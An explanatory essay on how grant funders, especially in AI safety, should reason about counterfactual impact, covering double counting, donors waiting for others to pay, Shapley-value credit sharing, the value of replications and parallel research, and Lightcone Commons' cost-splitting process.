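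A funder that refuses to estimate still has to decide, and ignoring the question usually means assuming the project would achieve nothing without the grant. Even a poor guess can improve on that assumption, and it often doesn't need to be precise. In the $60,000 example without the evening work, the chance of a second funder never turned the gain into a loss when both funders had equally good alternatives. If the second funder's other grants are worth only 20 units, the first funder gains only when that chance is below 25%. It then needs to know only which side of 25% the chance is on, and one email to the second funder may be enough to find out.

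## The criticism that the question discourages shared work

### Counting the same impact twice

A funder estimates its counterfactual impact by taking everyone else's decisions as given. When several funders do this for the same project, their estimates can add up to more than the project is worth. Suppose the $60,000 project, worth 100 units, needs $30,000 from each of two funders and cannot start with less. Each funder has a counterfactual impact of 100 units, because the project would not happen without it, so the two estimates total 200 units.

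Now suppose either funder would pay the whole $60,000 if the other gave nothing. Neither affects whether the project happens, so each has zero impact on it (leaving aside what the displaced money would buy), although the project is still worth 100.

Double counting can also lead funders to choose the wrong projects. Suppose again that the shared project needs both funders, but each could instead spend its $30,000 on a separate project worth 70 units. If each expects the other to join the shared project, joining seems to add 100 units and going alone only 70. So both join and produce 100 units, when two separate projects would have produced 140. They can reach 140 only if both switch. Neither has miscalculated, because switching while the other stayed would waste the other's $30,000.

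### Waiting for someone else to pay

When two funders want the same project and either would pay for it alone, both may wait for the other to pay. Lightcone Commons explains that in nonprofit funding "everyone wants to be last", because a funder that lets others pay has more left for the things it alone cares about.

Suppose each funder values the project at 100 units and its own best alternative use of $60,000 at 80, but sees no value in the other's alternative. Each would then value the possible outcomes as follows.

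| Who pays | Value to funder A | Value to funder B |
|---|---|---|
| A pays in full | 100 | 180 |
| B pays in full | 180 | 100 |
| Each pays half | 140 | 140 |
| Nobody pays | 80 | 80 |

A funder that pays in full gets 100. A funder that waits gets 180 if the other funder pays and 80 if neither does, so waiting looks better whenever the other is more than 20% likely to pay. If both wait, they get the worst result in the table.

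The problem disappears if each funder values the other's alternative as highly as its own, because both then get 180 no matter who pays. AI safety funders agree with each other more than most funders do, but not that much. Jaan Tallinn gives mostly to work on advanced AI, but he has also funded longevity research and advocacy for the legal rights of rivers. A funder who doubts the value of either has some reason to let Tallinn pay for the projects they both like.

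In 2014, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described the waiting problem in *Donor coordination and the "giver's dilemma"*. If two donors are each willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap, neither has a reason to be honest about their plans. Karnofsky's ideal solution was for the donors to be open with each other and each pay half.

That year, a donor privately told GiveWell that they would give $1 million to SCI, a charity that treats parasitic worm infections. GiveWell thought SCI should raise at most $6.3 million, while the donor would have preferred up to $8.3 million. If GiveWell had counted the gift towards its own target, SCI would still have raised $6.3 million and the gift would have added nothing. If the donor had kept quiet until the end of the year, SCI would have raised $7.3 million. GiveWell compromised on $6.8 million, so the gift added half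 as much as it would have if the donor had kept quiet. Applicants who tell each funder about the other can face the same penalty for honesty if each funder cuts its offer by the full amount the other might give.

The foundation Good Ventures was large enough to cancel out other donors' choices. If it had waited until December and topped up every charity to its target, it would hardly have mattered which of those charities an individual chose. Instead, it announced its grants before the main giving season. This may have only partly solved the problem. *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (2016) argued that donors can still displace each other's money from one year to the next. GiveWell had accepted that a gift might reduce Good Ventures' grant the following year, but thought the link was weak.

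*GiveWell and the problem of partial funding* objected that there was no need to treat other donors as adversaries before they started to hold back. It also argued that a fair share should reflect how much larger Good Ventures was than the other donors.

### Sharing the credit

The Shapley value, devised by Lloyd Shapley, is a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the people who produced it. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, describe it as roughly what each person would be expected to add if everyone joined in a random order. Each contributor's value is the average of what they add on joining, taken over every possible order, and with two funders there are only two orders.

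| Order of joining | Both needed: A adds | Both needed: B adds | Either enough: A adds | Either enough: B adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| B, then A | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Each funder gets 50 in both cases. Shapley values always add up to the value of the whole project, so there is no double counting. Interchangeable contributors get equal shares, and nobody gains credit by joining last.

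Some effective altruists conclude that funders should maximise their Shapley value instead of their counterfactual impact. This works in the example with two separate projects. Each funder's share of the joint project is 50, which is less than the 70 it could produce alone, so both choose their separate projects and the total rises from 100 to 140.

*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* (2022) applies the argument to the effective altruism movement as a whole. Donors who say they saved a life for $5,000 by buying bed nets leave out the officials who collected the malaria data, the local groups that handed out the nets and the families who used them. It also criticises the hope that "non-EA money" will pay for something, because this treats other funders as people to manoeuvre into paying rather than as potential partners.

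One reply is that a funder can't work out what to do from its fair share of the credit. Suppose funder B has already sent its $30,000 to the joint project and cannot get it back. If A joins, the two produce 100 units. If A goes alone because the 70 units it would produce exceed its Shapley value of 50, B's money is wasted and the total is only 70. A commenter on the 2022 post made the same point, that Shapley values give the wrong answer when other people's decisions are already fixed.

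The author agreed that the method is meant for decisions that are still open, but thought that most decisions are, because large funders give every year and other funders adjust to what they do. This seems right for funders who meet regularly over the same projects, but less so for a $60,000 request that one funder has already permanently turned down.

The table shows another limitation of the Shapley value. It is 50 whether the project needs both funders or only one, so it doesn't reflect what matters most to A's decision, which is whether the project would go ahead if A withdrew. Counterfactual impact does reflect this, because it is 100 when both funders are needed and zero when either is enough.

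Shapley values also require more information than donors usually have. In an example from Côté and Steuwer, a farmer moving a rock that takes two people to lift can calculate each person's share because she knows that two are enough. Ending a harmful custom such as footbinding is harder to analyse, because a campaign may achieve little until some unknown number of people have given up the custom, after which almost everyone does. To calculate anyone's share, a donor would have to know what every possible group of contributors could achieve. Côté and Steuwer are writing about global poverty, but a campaign for an AI safety law has a similar problem, since it may achieve very little unless the law passes. They also argue that looking at the results of past donations fails in such cases, so the missing information is no reason to trust an ordinary counterfactual estimate instead.

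The answer also depends on who counts as a contributor. If the project cannot happen without the researcher, dividing the credit three ways gives each funder 33.3 units instead of 50. In the original example, $60,000 bought 80 units elsewhere, so $30,000 would buy 40. Including the researcher could therefore lead a funder to reject a grant it would otherwise make, unless it divided the credit for its alternatives in the same way. Shapley values seem better suited to dividing credit or a bill afterwards than to deciding whether to make a grant.

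### Researchers working on the same problem

The question can put researchers off in a similar way. An applicant who has to explain why the work would not happen anyway may avoid any topic that others are already working on. That could discourage people from repeating an experiment, trying a different approach to a problem that already has a team, or joining that team.

The value of a replication depends on what people do with the result, so it can be high even though replication looks the most replaceable, because someone has already done the work. Suppose a published finding that a monitor catches sabotage by AI agents has a 70% chance of being right. A company that relies on the monitor gains 100 units if it works and loses 200 if it doesn't, for an average gain of 10. If a perfectly accurate replication came first, the company would use the monitor only if it worked, for an average gain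 of 70. The replication would add 60 units without producing anything new. A less accurate replication would add less, and one the company ignored would add nothing.

Joining an existing team can also look worse than it is. Suppose a team would produce 60 units of value without the applicant and 100 with them, while the applicant's own project would produce 30. The solo project is easier to present as something nobody else is doing, but joining the team adds 40 units rather than 30. The applicant can make that case by explaining what the team would have to leave out without them.

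The 2022 post uses Covid vaccines to argue that the usual reasoning undervalues rival attempts. In hindsight, the AstraZeneca, Pfizer and Moderna vaccines each seem to have had little counterfactual value, because the other two succeeded. Suppose that beforehand each team had an independent 50% chance of success. Each team then had a 12.5% chance of being the only one to succeed. These chances add up to 37.5%, but the chance that at least one team would succeed was 87.5%. The author worries that if a vaccine were worth only three times the bar for funding, funders using the 12.5% figure would pay for none of the teams.

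A commenter replied that 12.5% is right only if the other two teams are certain to go ahead. If they might drop out for the same reason, the figure changes, and teams that share a goal can talk to each other. A simple example supports this. Suppose each attempt uses money that could do 1 unit of good elsewhere, and a working vaccine is worth 3. The first attempt is worth 1.5, the second adds 0.75 and the third adds 0.375, so it is best to fund only one. But if three funders each assume the other two attempts will happen, they all value their own attempt at 0.375 and decline. Shapley values also lead all three to decline, because the attempts are worth 2.625 together and each one's share is 0.875, which is still below the cost. To get one attempt funded, the funders have to consider all three together.

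The same approach works for AI safety research. Suppose several teams attempt a problem whose solution is worth 100 units, and each has an independent 30% chance of solving it. The first attempt is worth 30 units. The second matters only if the first fails, so it adds 0.7 × 30 = 21, and the third adds 0.49 × 30 = 14.7.

Independence is a strong assumption, because AI safety teams often share ideas and methods. In the middle column below, all the teams rely on one assumption that has a 60% chance of being true. If it is true, each team has a 50% chance of success, and if it is false, they all fail, so each team's overall chance is still 30%. In the last column, the teams either all succeed or all fail.

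| | Independent attempts | One shared assumption | Succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt adds | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Second attempt adds | 21 | 15 | 0 |
| Third attempt adds | 14.7 | 7.5 | 0 |
| All three | 65.7 | 52.5 | 30 |

If the money for one attempt would buy 12 units elsewhere, a funder should pay for three attempts in the first column, two in the second and one in the third. Parallel work loses value as more teams join, but it becomes worthless only when every attempt would fail for the same reasons. Even then, a second team might finish sooner or find a method that complements the first.

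The criticism is valid against the shortcut of treating crowded work as replaceable, but not against a careful calculation. An applicant entering a crowded area should explain why their attempt might succeed if the others fail. A funder would learn more from "Both existing teams assume that the agent writes down its reasoning, and my method does not" than from a claim that the area is neglected.

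### How Lightcone Commons splits the cost

Lightcone Commons tries to solve the waiting problem by having funders accept a cost-sharing rule before they pay. Its S-process comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which described the software as having evaluators take turns allocating money to what they value most (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). On Lightcone Commons, funders can rank projects themselves or rank the evaluators they want to follow.

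When two funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose one has $10 million and would contribute up to $100,000 to a project, while the other has $5 million and would contribute up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 two to one, and the second funder pays the other $50,000 alone. The first pays about $66,700 and the second about $83,300.

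This doesn't remove the reason to hold back. If the first funder left the project off its list, the second would pay the whole $150,000, and the first would save $66,700 at no cost to the project. The first funder could also cut its bill to $50,000 by bringing only $5 million to the round. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), accepts that people can game the process somewhat, but "not without it being obvious". Mowshowitz was an evaluator in the first round and has taken part in SFF's process four times. His claim is plausible because funders can see how the bill would be split, and if one changes its final allocation, the others can change theirs. The round ends only when they all approve. Being noticed should matter most to funders who want to join later rounds.

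The platform also reduces the penalty for paying early. Some funders give individual grantors a budget for quick grants between rounds. If a grantor gives a project $10,000 and the next round awards it $60,000, the first $10,000 goes back into the grantor's budget and the project receives the other $50,000. The grantor can therefore help a project start sooner without paying for something the round would have funded anyway.

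Double counting is harder to avoid. *Lightcone Commons* listed $10 million from Tallinn for the first round, on condition that other funders gave $10 million. If those funders gave exactly that much, each could claim to have unlocked all of Tallinn's money. Applicants can make similar claims when a donor has promised to match whatever they raise. SFF's process had special rules for these matching pledges, but Lightcone Commons evaluators treat them as ordinary evidence of cost-effectiveness, which makes sense because the donor might have given the money anyway.

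None of the application form's four required parts covers what would happen without a grant. The closest is "What would you do with funding?" A range of budgets is especially useful here because evaluators decide how much to give each project. Applicants should put the small and large versions of a project in one application. Otherwise, according to the platform's application page, different funders might pay for two versions that cannot both go ahead. Applicants can also edit the form after submitting it to add another funder's decision.

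Evaluators may have little time to work out who else is doing similar work. Mowshowitz says that SFF's 2026 round had more than 200 applications after filtering, and that evaluators were supposed to spend 30 hours on it. That is less than nine minutes per application, though he often spent much longer. Lightcone Commons lets evaluators skip areas they don't know, which should help, but applicants can still save them some work by naming the nearest team, as the sample answer does.

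Lightcone Commons has published a report on its first round, but a list of grants cannot show whether funders waited less than they otherwise would have. Rerunning the software without one funder would give a better idea. In the example above, the project would still get $150,000 without the $10 million funder, so by this measure that funder's $66,700 adds nothing. Without the $5 million funder, the project would get only $100,000, so that funder's $83,300 adds $50,000. These figures depend on the remaining funder keeping to its stated limit, which it might not do if it saw the other leave.
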